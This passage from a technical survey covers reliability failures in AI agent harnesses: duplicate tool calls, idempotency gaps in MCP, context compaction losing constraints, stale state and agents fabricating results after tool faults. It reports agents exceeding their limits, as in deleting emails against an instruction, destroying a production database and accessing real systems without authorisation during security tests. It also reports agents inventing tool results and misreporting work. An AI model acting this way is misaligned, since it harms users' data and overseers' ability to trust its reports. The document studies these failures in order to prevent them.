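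The ledger entries are missing mostly because the ablation removes the step that writes them. It removes four related features at once, so the study can't show which of these features the other 100 recoveries depended on.

### Lost replies, cost and limits

In the original trials, Xu couldn't verify that the lost and delayed replies had occurred, so left those results as unknown. A supplement repeated this part with better records. The three simpler versions each repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials, while the full runtime never did. Without reconciliation, the outcome was ambiguous in all 100 trials on Linux and in all 99 that produced a result on Windows, whereas the full runtime recovered every time.

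The simpler versions duplicated all the alerts and ticket updates, but never the third operation, which changes a case's state. That operation requires the case to be in a particular state. After the first change it no longer was, so the target rejected the second. A payments tool that rejects a second payment of the same invoice would have similar protection without an idempotency key. The study counts repeated operations, not the harm they cause, and a repeated ticket update may leave the ticket unchanged.

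The safeguards slowed the full runtime to about one-seventh of B0's speed in trials without faults. It completed 3.0 operations per second against B0's 20.6 on Windows, and 41.9 against 318.8 on Linux. Its median latency on Windows was 91 milliseconds higher. This slowdown is usually acceptable for one agent that waits seconds for each model response, but it would matter for a service that many agents share. Refusing unauthorised actions, on its own, caused no measurable slowdown.

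The full runtime doesn't mark an action complete until it has saved the evidence. This safeguard also created unknown outcomes. When Xu made evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, although some had taken effect exactly once, as intended.

The trials reuse 24 cases, so 0 of 200 doesn't represent 200 independent successes. The Windows and Linux runs used the same inputs and implementation, so the second platform is a consistency check, not a replication. Each run used a single machine and a target that Xu built to honour keys and answer queries. No model wrote a new call after a fault. A reworded retry would have been a harder test, because the runtime's key includes a hash of the call's contents.

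### Checking before retrying

A harness can also reconcile calls without keeping a full ledger. In August 2026, Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that passes on any clear success or failure. If a call times out, the wrapper waits, then runs a read-only check for the intended change. It repeats the call only if the change is absent.

They ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulator on two tasks, activating a customer and recording an invoice, with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, 35% of actions timed out after the harness had sent them. The table gives the share of runs with duplicate effects:

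| Fault level | Customer, plain retry | Customer, wrapper | Invoice, plain retry | Invoice, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Four of the six reductions are statistically significant at the 5% level. At the high fault level, the wrapper also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64% to 100%. That task's formal success condition covers the customer's status but not the number of welcome messages, so a run could succeed and still send a duplicate message.

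The comparison favours the wrapper, because the researchers told the plain-retry agent to repeat failed calls without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. In a separate test on the customer task, they added a version that checks but never retries:

| Version | Success | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 58% | 42% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |
| Check only | 80% | 20% |

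The gain thus came from the check, and the retry added no visible benefit. Duplicates can still occur with a check, because it may read old data. Someone also has to write a check for each kind of action, since the wrapper can't infer from a call what the finished result should look like.

### Sagas, durable execution and transactional runtimes

Database researchers developed related methods long before AI agents. A saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, divides a long job into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a trip falls through after the agent has booked a hotel, the compensating action is to cancel the room. Irreversible effects and unknown outcomes are a problem for sagas too.

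Durable execution saves the result of each step, so a program that crashes can continue without repeating finished steps. But if the program crashes after making a payment and before saving the result, the saved record doesn't show whether the payment went through.

Trofimov and Novikov compare six recent systems that bring such methods to agents. Atomix and Cordon delay effects until the workflow is ready to commit, while RAC compensates for completed steps when a workflow fails. CoAgent orders conflicting calls from several agents, and Shepherd sorts effects by how reversible they are. ACRFence, so far only a proposal, is meant to stop an agent from repeating effects when it restarts from a checkpoint.

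None of the six covers every anomaly in the catalogue described earlier. They also depend on information that their developers attach to each tool, such as how to undo a call or whether it accepts a key. Atomix and Cordon, for example, only partly protect against duplicates, and only for tools that are already idempotent. A developer who connects a tool from an unfamiliar server has to find this information separately.

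### What tools declare today

MCP lets a server attach four hints to a tool. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) gives their meanings and the values that a client should assume when they are absent:

| Hint | If true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Calling the tool again with the same arguments is safe | False |
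| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True |

A harness could use `idempotentHint` to decide whether to retry automatically. But the hint covers only calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't help if the model rewrites the call.

The maintainers distinguish between a hint, which should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong, and a contract, which is useful only if it is true. By that standard, a statement that a payment is safe to repeat has to be a contract, because a harness that retries the payment when the statement is false can pay twice.

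To find out how servers use the hints, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. They requested tool lists from 9,234 remote servers, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. One publisher, Pipeworx, accounted for 44,227 of these (45.0%) and set all four hints on every one. The averages therefore depend heavily on whether the count includes it:

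| Share of tools | All tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% |

The figures without Pipeworx are a better guide to what most publishers do. Even a complete set of hints may come from a template, so it isn't good evidence that someone considered each tool. Only 3.1% of all tools are marked as destructive.

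The census doesn't cover servers that run only on a user's own machine, and it records what tools declare, not how they behave. Some tools may handle repeated calls safely without declaring it, and others may wrongly declare that they do.

### Tasks and the missing key

MCP's tasks feature, which lets a client check on a long job, could have solved part of the problem. In the original proposal, *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), the caller chose the task's identifier before sending the request, so a client that never got a reply could still use it to ask about the job.

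When Model Context Protocol released tasks in November 2025, the receiver generated the identifier instead. The July 2026 revision moved tasks into an optional extension, which keeps this arrangement and lets the server decide whether to create a task. Under the extension's rules, a server may return the identifier only after it has saved the task, so a client that has the identifier can look the task up immediately. The reply containing the identifier can still get lost, however. The extension also removed the command that lists tasks to protect privacy, because many servers can't tell which client a task belongs to. A client that never receives the identifier therefore can't use that command to find its task.

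As of December 2026, MCP has no standard idempotency key. In March, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), a draft change to MCP's Python SDK, proposed an `idempotencyKey` field and automatic retries that reuse the key. It came out of discussions in MCP's financial services group. A maintainer closed the draft the same day because the SDK can't add fields that the specification lacks. The maintainer said the project had left keys to a later proposal, which nobody had filed yet.

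Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers July's revision, lists no such field, and Model Context Protocol has listed only minor changes since then. Its *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four active proposals for the group that works on tool hints, but their titles concern preflight checks, trust, general annotations and model preferences.

Idempotency keys are now more necessary, because the July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to reissue a request after a broken connection. The server should stop work on the lost request "as soon as practical", according to the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), but a bank may already have made a payment by then. Without a key, the reissued request could make the payment again.

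The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency. The guidance places that responsibility on the client side, where it says developers may overlook it. Munjal insists in his slides that only the server can enforce it. The client has to keep the idempotency key the same across retries and the server has to act on it, which is a good reason to put the field in the shared standard.

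### What richer contracts would cost

Each guarantee a tool offers adds work for its author. To support idempotency keys, the author has to store them with their results, handle two copies of a call that arrive at once, and choose when to delete old records. If the tool passes work to another company's system, the author may not be able to provide the guarantee at all. MCP's maintainers made the hints optional to make servers easier to write, and they acknowledge that coverage is uneven as a result.

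Requiring a contract for every tool would be excessive. A weather forecast doesn't need an idempotency key, and at least 26% of the tools outside Pipeworx are already marked read-only. The case for requiring one is much stronger for payments. A company that makes 1,000 payments a day and loses 0.1% of replies would average about one duplicate a day if its harness simply retried those payments.

A sensible first step would be to add an optional standard field for the idempotency key and a way for a tool to declare that it honours the key and returns the original result when a call is repeated. A harness could then handle retries the same way for every tool that supports the key, and other tool authors wouldn't have to change anything. Companies that run both the client and the server can already try this with a private field in MCP's metadata, though ordinary clients won't recognise it. Requiring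 every tool to include the declaration could backfire if publishers copied it from a template, because a harness would then retry payments that the server can't recognise as repeats.

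## When the model and the harness disagree about the state of the world

An agent can fail even when every call and reply arrives intact. Suppose the agent reads a list of unpaid invoices at noon, a clerk pays INV-2041 by hand at 12:30, and the agent pays it again at 1:00. This failure comes from a state assumption, a belief that one part of the system acts on after another part has made it false.

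The outside system, the harness and the model each hold a copy of the facts about the state of the world, and different events change each copy. A payment changes the outside system, a crash can wipe the harness's records, and a summary rewrites the model's context. An outdated copy causes a failure only when something acts on it.

### Summaries that leave things out

Chen and colleagues describe Codex issue 5957, in which the agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted the conversation into a short note. The note left out the edits. The agent then drew up a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started.

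Compaction is fairly common in long coding work. In SyFI TraceLab, a collection of coding-agent sessions, 4.4% of 5,319 Claude sessions and 17.4% of 2,739 Codex sessions had at least one compaction. Most compactions followed a tool result rather than a user message, so the agent usually continued from the summary without anyone guiding it. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that performance in OpenAI's own evaluations fell as compactions accumulated in a session. The Codex team changed the harness to avoid summarising earlier summaries.

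An agent that loses track of its edits can read the files again, but a restriction from the user may exist only in the conversation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says this had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent started deleting emails. Yue couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

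Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They used 20 random seeds and five wordings of a message that told the agent to continue but didn't authorise any deletion:

| Condition | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

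The summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction. Repeating the instruction afterwards helped but didn't restore the earlier behaviour, possibly because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

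Wang and colleagues also inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. The summarising methods they tested kept only 17% of the constraints on average. This was a harsh test, because most of the methods used small open-weight models, and one of the three scenarios joined an average of 128 separate chat logs and put the constraint in the first message. A sensible summary might well leave out that constraint as no longer relevant.

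Real coding sessions show smaller losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 sessions in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the losses varied greatly by type:

| Type of instruction | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
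| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

A language model made these judgements and put the overall loss at 19%, while a judge from another model family put it at 24.5%. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarising model keeps what it needs to continue the task. An agent can continue the task without knowing, for example, that the user told it to leave a folder alone.

The losses also build up over repeated summaries. In a separate experiment, Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summarising prompt asked the model to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that has been dropped rarely returns. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus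 4.6 omitted 0.51. The study doesn't show that the missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

A more reliable approach is to store the user's constraints separately and attach them to every summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, over 90% of constraints survived in all three scenarios, and the model followed them in 93.4% to 96.3% of tests.

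A harness can also damage the context by deleting part of it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on 26 March 2026 that was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the harness kept clearing it on every later turn. The model could still see its actions but not its reasons for them, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and the engineers took over a week to find the bug, which they fixed on 10 April.

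### Handoffs and turns that end early

In Codex issue 13491, a helper agent started helpers of its own. The harness listed it as a helper with one task, but its context held a copy of the main agent's long history of planning and delegating work, and the model acted on that history.

Copying the conversation gives a helper the background to its task. Starting the helper with an empty context would avoid the conflict over roles, but the helper might then lack the user's restrictions. A harness could instead pass on the task and the restrictions, and withhold the tool that starts new agents, so that the helper couldn't delegate however it interpreted its context.

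A user can also act on a false belief about the agent. In Codex issue 10828, the agent wrote "I'm continuing now" and promised results when the work was complete, but the turn had ended and no work followed. The usual stopping rule can cause this, because a message without a tool call ends the loop even if the agent says in it that it will continue.

One user proposed that Codex notify people whenever a run stops unexpectedly. According to Chen and colleagues, a developer replied that the team could do little except improve the model through training. Training may make such promises rarer, but the harness already detects when a turn has ended and can display that without checking whether the model's message was true.

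### Acting on an old reading

In Codex issue 5807, a user changed a file while the agent was working, and the agent overwrote the changes without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

The reply doesn't explain why the check fell short. One plausible reason is that a version check only detects a change, and the model still has to read the new version and preserve the user's work. An agent may also write to files through shell commands that bypass the check. Even so, refusing an edit based on an outdated version would turn a silent loss into an error that the model can respond to.

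The outdated copy can be a whole project. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user reports that the agent replaced a working project with an old clone, despite a setting meant to make it ask before unsafe actions.

Sometimes the agent's belief was never true. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that Google's Gemini CLI destroyed Anuraag Gupta's files in July 2025. Gupta had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. According to a press report in the database, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent didn't recognise this and went ahead with the moves.

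If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name instead. The next file moved there gets the same name and overwrites the first. Gupta lost all but one file this way. Listing the new folder before the first move would have shown that it didn't exist.

Long-term memory can preserve an old reading across sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which agents with append-only memory stores did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. A payments agent with an append-only store could keep a supplier's old bank account beside the new one, with nothing to indicate which is current.

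Two agents can mislead each other in the same way. Suppose both work through the list of unpaid invoices:

```
09:00  Agent A reads: INV-2041 unpaid
09:01  Agent B reads: INV-2041 unpaid
09:02  Agent A pays INV-2041, key A-771
09:03  Agent B pays INV-2041, key B-302
```

Each harness has generated its own idempotency key, so the server does not recognize the second payment as a repeat. The keys prevent duplicates when one agent retries a payment, but not when two agents pay the same invoice. The agents could avoid the duplicate by deriving the key from the invoice number, or the server could refuse to pay an invoice twice. If the agents write to a shared file instead, the later write may erase the earlier one. Trofimov and Novikov include such conflicting effects in their catalogue of anomalies.

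### Restoring a session but not the world

A checkpoint saves an agent's context and working files so that the agent can return to them later. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 10:00, the agent pays invoice INV-2041 at 10:05, and the process crashes at 10:10. If the harness restores everything to its 10:00 state, both the context and the harness's records will list the invoice as unpaid, even though the agent has already paid it.

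The agent may then pay again. If the harness generated the idempotency key after the 10:00 checkpoint, the restored session won't have it and will create a new one. The harness should therefore keep its log of outgoing calls and their keys outside the checkpoint, so that restoring the session doesn't rewind the log.

An old record did serious damage to a course website run by Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata and describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing everything it manages. The loss happened in February 2026, in five steps:

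1. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without the file. Terraform treated its absence as a sign that no infrastructure existed and began creating duplicates.
2. Grigorev cancelled the operation and told the agent to delete the duplicates.
3. Grigorev then copied over an archive from the old computer, intending it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current file with an old one that described the live website.
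5. The agent ran Terraform's destroy command as a simpler way to remove the duplicates. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of course submissions, together with its automated backups.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which meant the automation could not correctly distinguish what was "real" from what was safe to delete. A person who ran the same commands with the same file would have lost the same database. But the agent made the mistake harder to catch, because Grigorev hadn't noticed it replacing the file. Amazon's cloud service restored the data about a day later.

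An interruption between two calls can leave a similar gap. According to Tibo, Codex sometimes failed to apply an edit and resorted to deleting the file and creating it again. If the user stops the agent before it recreates the file, the file is gone, even though the model may have planned a harmless replacement.

### A simulation with an internet connection

A model's false belief can come from the prompt itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

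In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. The September assessment revised this view after finding that the models tended to disregard or misread considerable evidence that the internet was real, a tendency Anthropic calls biased reasoning. It also found that the models were reckless, in that they kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm.

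Two experiments with Claude Mythos 5 support the revision. In the first, the researchers showed single tool results from the incident to separate instances of the model, without the earlier conversation. These instances were much more likely to read the results as signs of a real system. In the second, they edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged more risk of harm, but its actions didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous.

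The other models behaved differently. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake, but in reruns of the episode it usually continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise authorised the attack.

These incidents began with a prompt that described the environment as isolated, which the misconfiguration had made false. Assuming the prompt was correct doesn't fully explain what the models did next, because they had evidence that it was wrong. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and that Claude should behave well when such safeguards fail.

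In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the environment really was simulated this time. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Which copy to trust

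No single copy is the best source for every fact. A majority vote doesn't work either, as the restored session shows. It makes more sense to choose the source by the kind of question:

| Question | Best source | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the supplier get the money? | The payments system | Its records may lag behind |
| Which calls did the agent send? | The harness's log | A restore may rewind the log |
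| Is the agent still working? | The harness | The model's last message may promise more work |
| What did the user forbid? | The user's own words | A summary may omit them |
| Is this a simulation? | A check of the environment from outside | The prompt may be wrong |

The model's own account isn't the best source for any of these questions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent caused a database loss. Its user, Jason Lemkin, told Fortune (2025) that the agent had given a wrong account of the database and that the right response would have been to challenge it.

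A simpler rule, re-reading the outside world before every action, would have helped in several of the cases above. Gemini CLI would have found that the new folder didn't exist, and Codex would have seen the user's edits. But the rule has three limits.

Re-reading files takes time and fills the context. Reading a 4,000-token file again before each of 40 edits adds 160,000 tokens, enough to trigger compaction under the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tested. The compaction may then remove what the agent has just read. A forum post from August 2026, *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, describes an agent that spent over three hours reading files, losing them in a compaction and reading them again. A harness can reduce re-reading by checking file versions itself and telling the model only about changes.

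Re-reading also leaves a gap before the action. Suppose other people change a file at random moments, at an average rate $\lambda$, and the agent writes to it a time $\Delta$ after reading it. The probability that the agent's copy is out of date is

$$P(\text{stale}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda \Delta}$$

If a file changes at random times, six times an hour on average, the chance that it changes between an agent's read and its write is 63% when they are ten minutes apart and still 1.7% when they are ten seconds apart. To rule out overwriting a change the agent hasn't seen, the system that stores the file has to compare versions and write in one indivisible step, rejecting any edit based on an old version. Many databases can do this, but an ordinary command that writes a file doesn't.

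Finally, an agent can't recover some facts by checking the systems it works with. If a payments system has no status query, the agent can't ask it whether a lost request led to a payment. An inbox has no record of its owner's instruction to wait, so an agent that has lost the instruction can reread every email and still delete them. The harness has to keep such instructions word for word, and if it no longer has them, it should ask the user before the agent deletes anything.

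## How models respond when a tool fails

Suppose the model calls `pay_invoice` for INV-2041 and the harness returns a timeout error. The model may notice the failure, change its next action, complete the task correctly and tell the clerk the truth about what happened. It can do any of these without the others. If the bank paid despite the timeout, the invoice is paid even if the model ignores the error. A model that notices the error and tries another method may still fail to pay the invoice, and it can then either admit this or falsely report that the invoice was paid.

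### Loud and quiet failures

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) separately measured whether models noticed a failure, changed their actions and recovered. It tested three pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model, which thinks at length before it acts, and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The models worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a trading account.

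In a loud failure, the tool call returned an explicit error because the tool had timed out, disappeared or had an argument renamed. In a quiet failure, the call returned a result with the right form but the wrong content, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. Kraishan excluded 226 of the 1,920 trials because the fault never occurred in them.

| What the tool returned | Trials | Model treated the result as a problem |
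|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

The three kinds of loud failure had almost identical rates (91.2% to 91.6%), although each requires a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error signal more than to the content of a result.

The last row makes the 58.8% less impressive. If models would have raised a problem after 26.8% of results whether or not the value was wrong, they actually detected (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the wrong values.

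A language model judged whether the agent had noticed a problem. It agreed with Kraishan's own coding in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded. The judge could rely only on what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it.

The reasoning models noticed problems less often than their counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Recovery rates did not differ reliably between the two groups. Much of the difference in noticing and changing action comes from the Qwen3 pair, which differed by 16.6 and 17.8 points, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

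### Why a recovery rate needs a baseline

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. But two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because models choose their words partly at random. A fault with no effect would therefore produce a recovery rate of about 63%.

This doesn't mean that the models went astray in a third of their runs. If a model reaches end state $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent runs agree with probability

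$$A = \sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model reaches the same end state in 80% of its runs and a different one in each of the rest, any two runs will match only about 64% of the time. Two runs can also make the same mistake, so a match doesn't mean that either succeeded.

| Fault | Runs that matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed argument | 59.2% |
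| Missing tool | 39.9% |

With timeouts, recovery was less than four points below the baseline, which is within ordinary variation. It was 40 points below a perfect score, but most of that gap is also present in the baseline. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The baseline also varies between models, from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking to 41.7% for both DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 reasoning model.

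Wrong values can still do harm, despite the 60.4% figure. If a tool reports the wrong account balance and the model passes it on, the account is unchanged but the user has the wrong balance.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. Among trials with the same kind of fault, agents that noticed it recovered somewhat more often, but part of that difference disappears after adjusting for which model was used.

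### Larger models on ToolMaze

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with simulated tools. Each fault is explicit or hidden, and temporary or permanent. A tool with a hidden fault might return a negative number of items in stock. To pass, the model has to retry after a temporary fault and switch to another tool after a permanent one, or stop if no alternative exists.

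The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned of tool failures and outlined ways to recover. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models completed:

| Model and prompt | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary hidden fault | Permanent hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
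| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warning | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was similar. The warning raised its average over the four kinds of fault from 31.2% to 43.6%.

In both studies, models found hidden faults harder to handle, but the results on prompts seem to conflict. When Kraishan asked the two Claude models to check whether each result was what they expected, the models caught no more wrong values than without the prompt (59.6%, against 60.6%). The ToolMaze warning was more detailed, with a statement that tools might fail and instructions for what to do about it. ToolMaze also used larger models, and a negative stock count is easier to recognise as wrong than a number that is 20% too high.

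### The same error in a different place

The position of a tool error message in a long conversation affects what a model does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The correct response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, fix the call after an error that named a bad argument, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

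The researchers compared five conditions. In four of them, the software that serves the model added a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." In three of those, it also added a note restating the failed call and the error.

| Condition | The failed call and its result | What the software added |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Stayed in the conversation | Nothing |
| C1 | Stayed | Guidance at the end of the tool result |
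| C2 | Disappeared | Note and guidance, usually at the end of the user's request |
| C3 | Stayed | Note and guidance in a new user message |
| C4 | Disappeared | Note and guidance in a new user message |

In C0, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. In C2, all six repeated it every time. However, C2 also kept Llama models from giving up when they should have. Llama-3.3-70B correctly gave up after an unrecoverable error in 95% of cases in C0, 2% in C2 and 100% in C3.

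C3 was therefore the best compromise, though not the best condition for every model. On errors inserted into recorded coding sessions, it raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 points over C0 for both of the Qwen3.6 models tested. Much of that gain may come from the guidance, which tells the model the right answer. Comparing C3 with C1 is a better test of delivery because both include the same guidance, although C3 also adds the note. C3 did better than C1 in five of seven smaller models and five of six larger ones.

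On explicit errors in ToolMaze, C3 raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The software had to infer the type of each error from its text, and it gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of errors. When the researchers supplied the exact error type instead, the models scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though the guidance was back in the tool result. If a harness has information about why a tool failed, it should therefore give the model that reason in plain words.

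C3 made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks (−1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger). The software gave no guidance about missing tools, the only fault that clearly lowered recovery in Kraishan's study. The other faults had lowered recovery so little that there was little room for improvement.

The researchers recommend the guidance to retry only for calls that are safe to repeat, so it would not suit `pay_invoice`.

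### Repeating a failed call

Models can also repeat a call too often. In Kraishan's trials, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the kind of fault. They used identical arguments each time in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials. A harness that checks only for identical calls would miss nearly all of these repeated calls, though many were probably reasonable attempts to fix the call.

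Models sometimes repeat a call even after an error message prohibits it. A thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes a model that kept calling a function after the application had replied that it didn't allow repeated calls with the same arguments. Another user's account, *Incident Report*, describes Gemini CLI listing the right arguments in its plan and then sending the call without them. It acknowledged the validation error but made the same mistake on the next turn. A clearer error message would not have helped in that case, because the model had already identified the missing arguments.

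A reply in the Gemini 2.5 Pro thread recommends stopping such loops outside the model. The application computes a signature from the tool's name, its arguments and the version of the relevant state, and blocks any call whose signature matches an earlier one. The signature includes the state version because repeating a call can be useful after something has changed, for instance when an agent reruns its tests after editing the code.

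### Invented results

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents ultimately tell the user. The researchers gave four models 30 tasks with real files, databases and shell commands, caused nine types of fault, and compared each final answer with the known correct one. They counted an answer as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported the problem or gave no result.

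| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often.

Partial results were the most dangerous fault, and agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of those runs. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

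Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of a tool's reply causes fabrication by changing only the reply in an otherwise identical fault. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial. The researchers explain this as "silent ingestion", in which agents accept faulty data when they first see it and build an answer on it.

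They also found fewer fabrications among agents that retried a failing call, with a rate of 20.7% for at most one retry and 7.0% for three or more. This is weaker evidence than it looks that retrying reduces fabrication, because runs with partial results show no visible error to retry and so all fall into the low-retry group. When the tool plainly refused access, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

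Telling the models never to fabricate lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial results (38% before and 40% after). An agent can't follow that instruction if it doesn't know its data are incomplete. Removing the models' written reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%. This is consistent with Kraishan's result, because the ordinary models in that study could still write a few sentences between calls. Some reasoning seems to help agents catch bad data, but longer reasoning may not help further.

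Sometimes the model invents a result for a call that never ran. CrewAI issue 3154, *Agent does not actually invoke tools, only simulates tool usage*, reports an agent that wrote a web search request, a made-up result and a final answer in one response. The logs contained no search. CrewAI's parser ended the run when it found the final answer, before any tool could run. Harnesses that have the model write tool calls as text usually stop it just before the place where the real result belongs. If a custom model's server ignores the instruction to stop, the model keeps writing, which may be what happened here.

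The harness can catch this case by rejecting any response that contains both a tool request and a final answer. The Codex agent that listed browser checks it had never made is harder to catch because its reply was an ordinary message, so someone would have to compare the message with the log of calls.

### Interface failure or dishonesty

If the payments server replies "Paid" without paying and the model repeats this, the model has reported its evidence accurately and the interface is at fault. If the server replies that the payment failed and the model writes "Paid", a fault in the interface can't explain the false report. I would call a report dishonest if the model asserts something it has recognised as false or knowingly made up. It is hard to observe what a model has recognised, so most cases have to be judged on indirect evidence.

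| What the model received | What it reported | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A false "Paid" | "Paid" | Interface failure |
| Half the rows, with no warning | Their sum as the total | Interface failure, perhaps with a missed clue |
| A garbled or redacted value | The value as it stood | Poor checking |
| A refusal of access | A file of results | Fabrication by the model |

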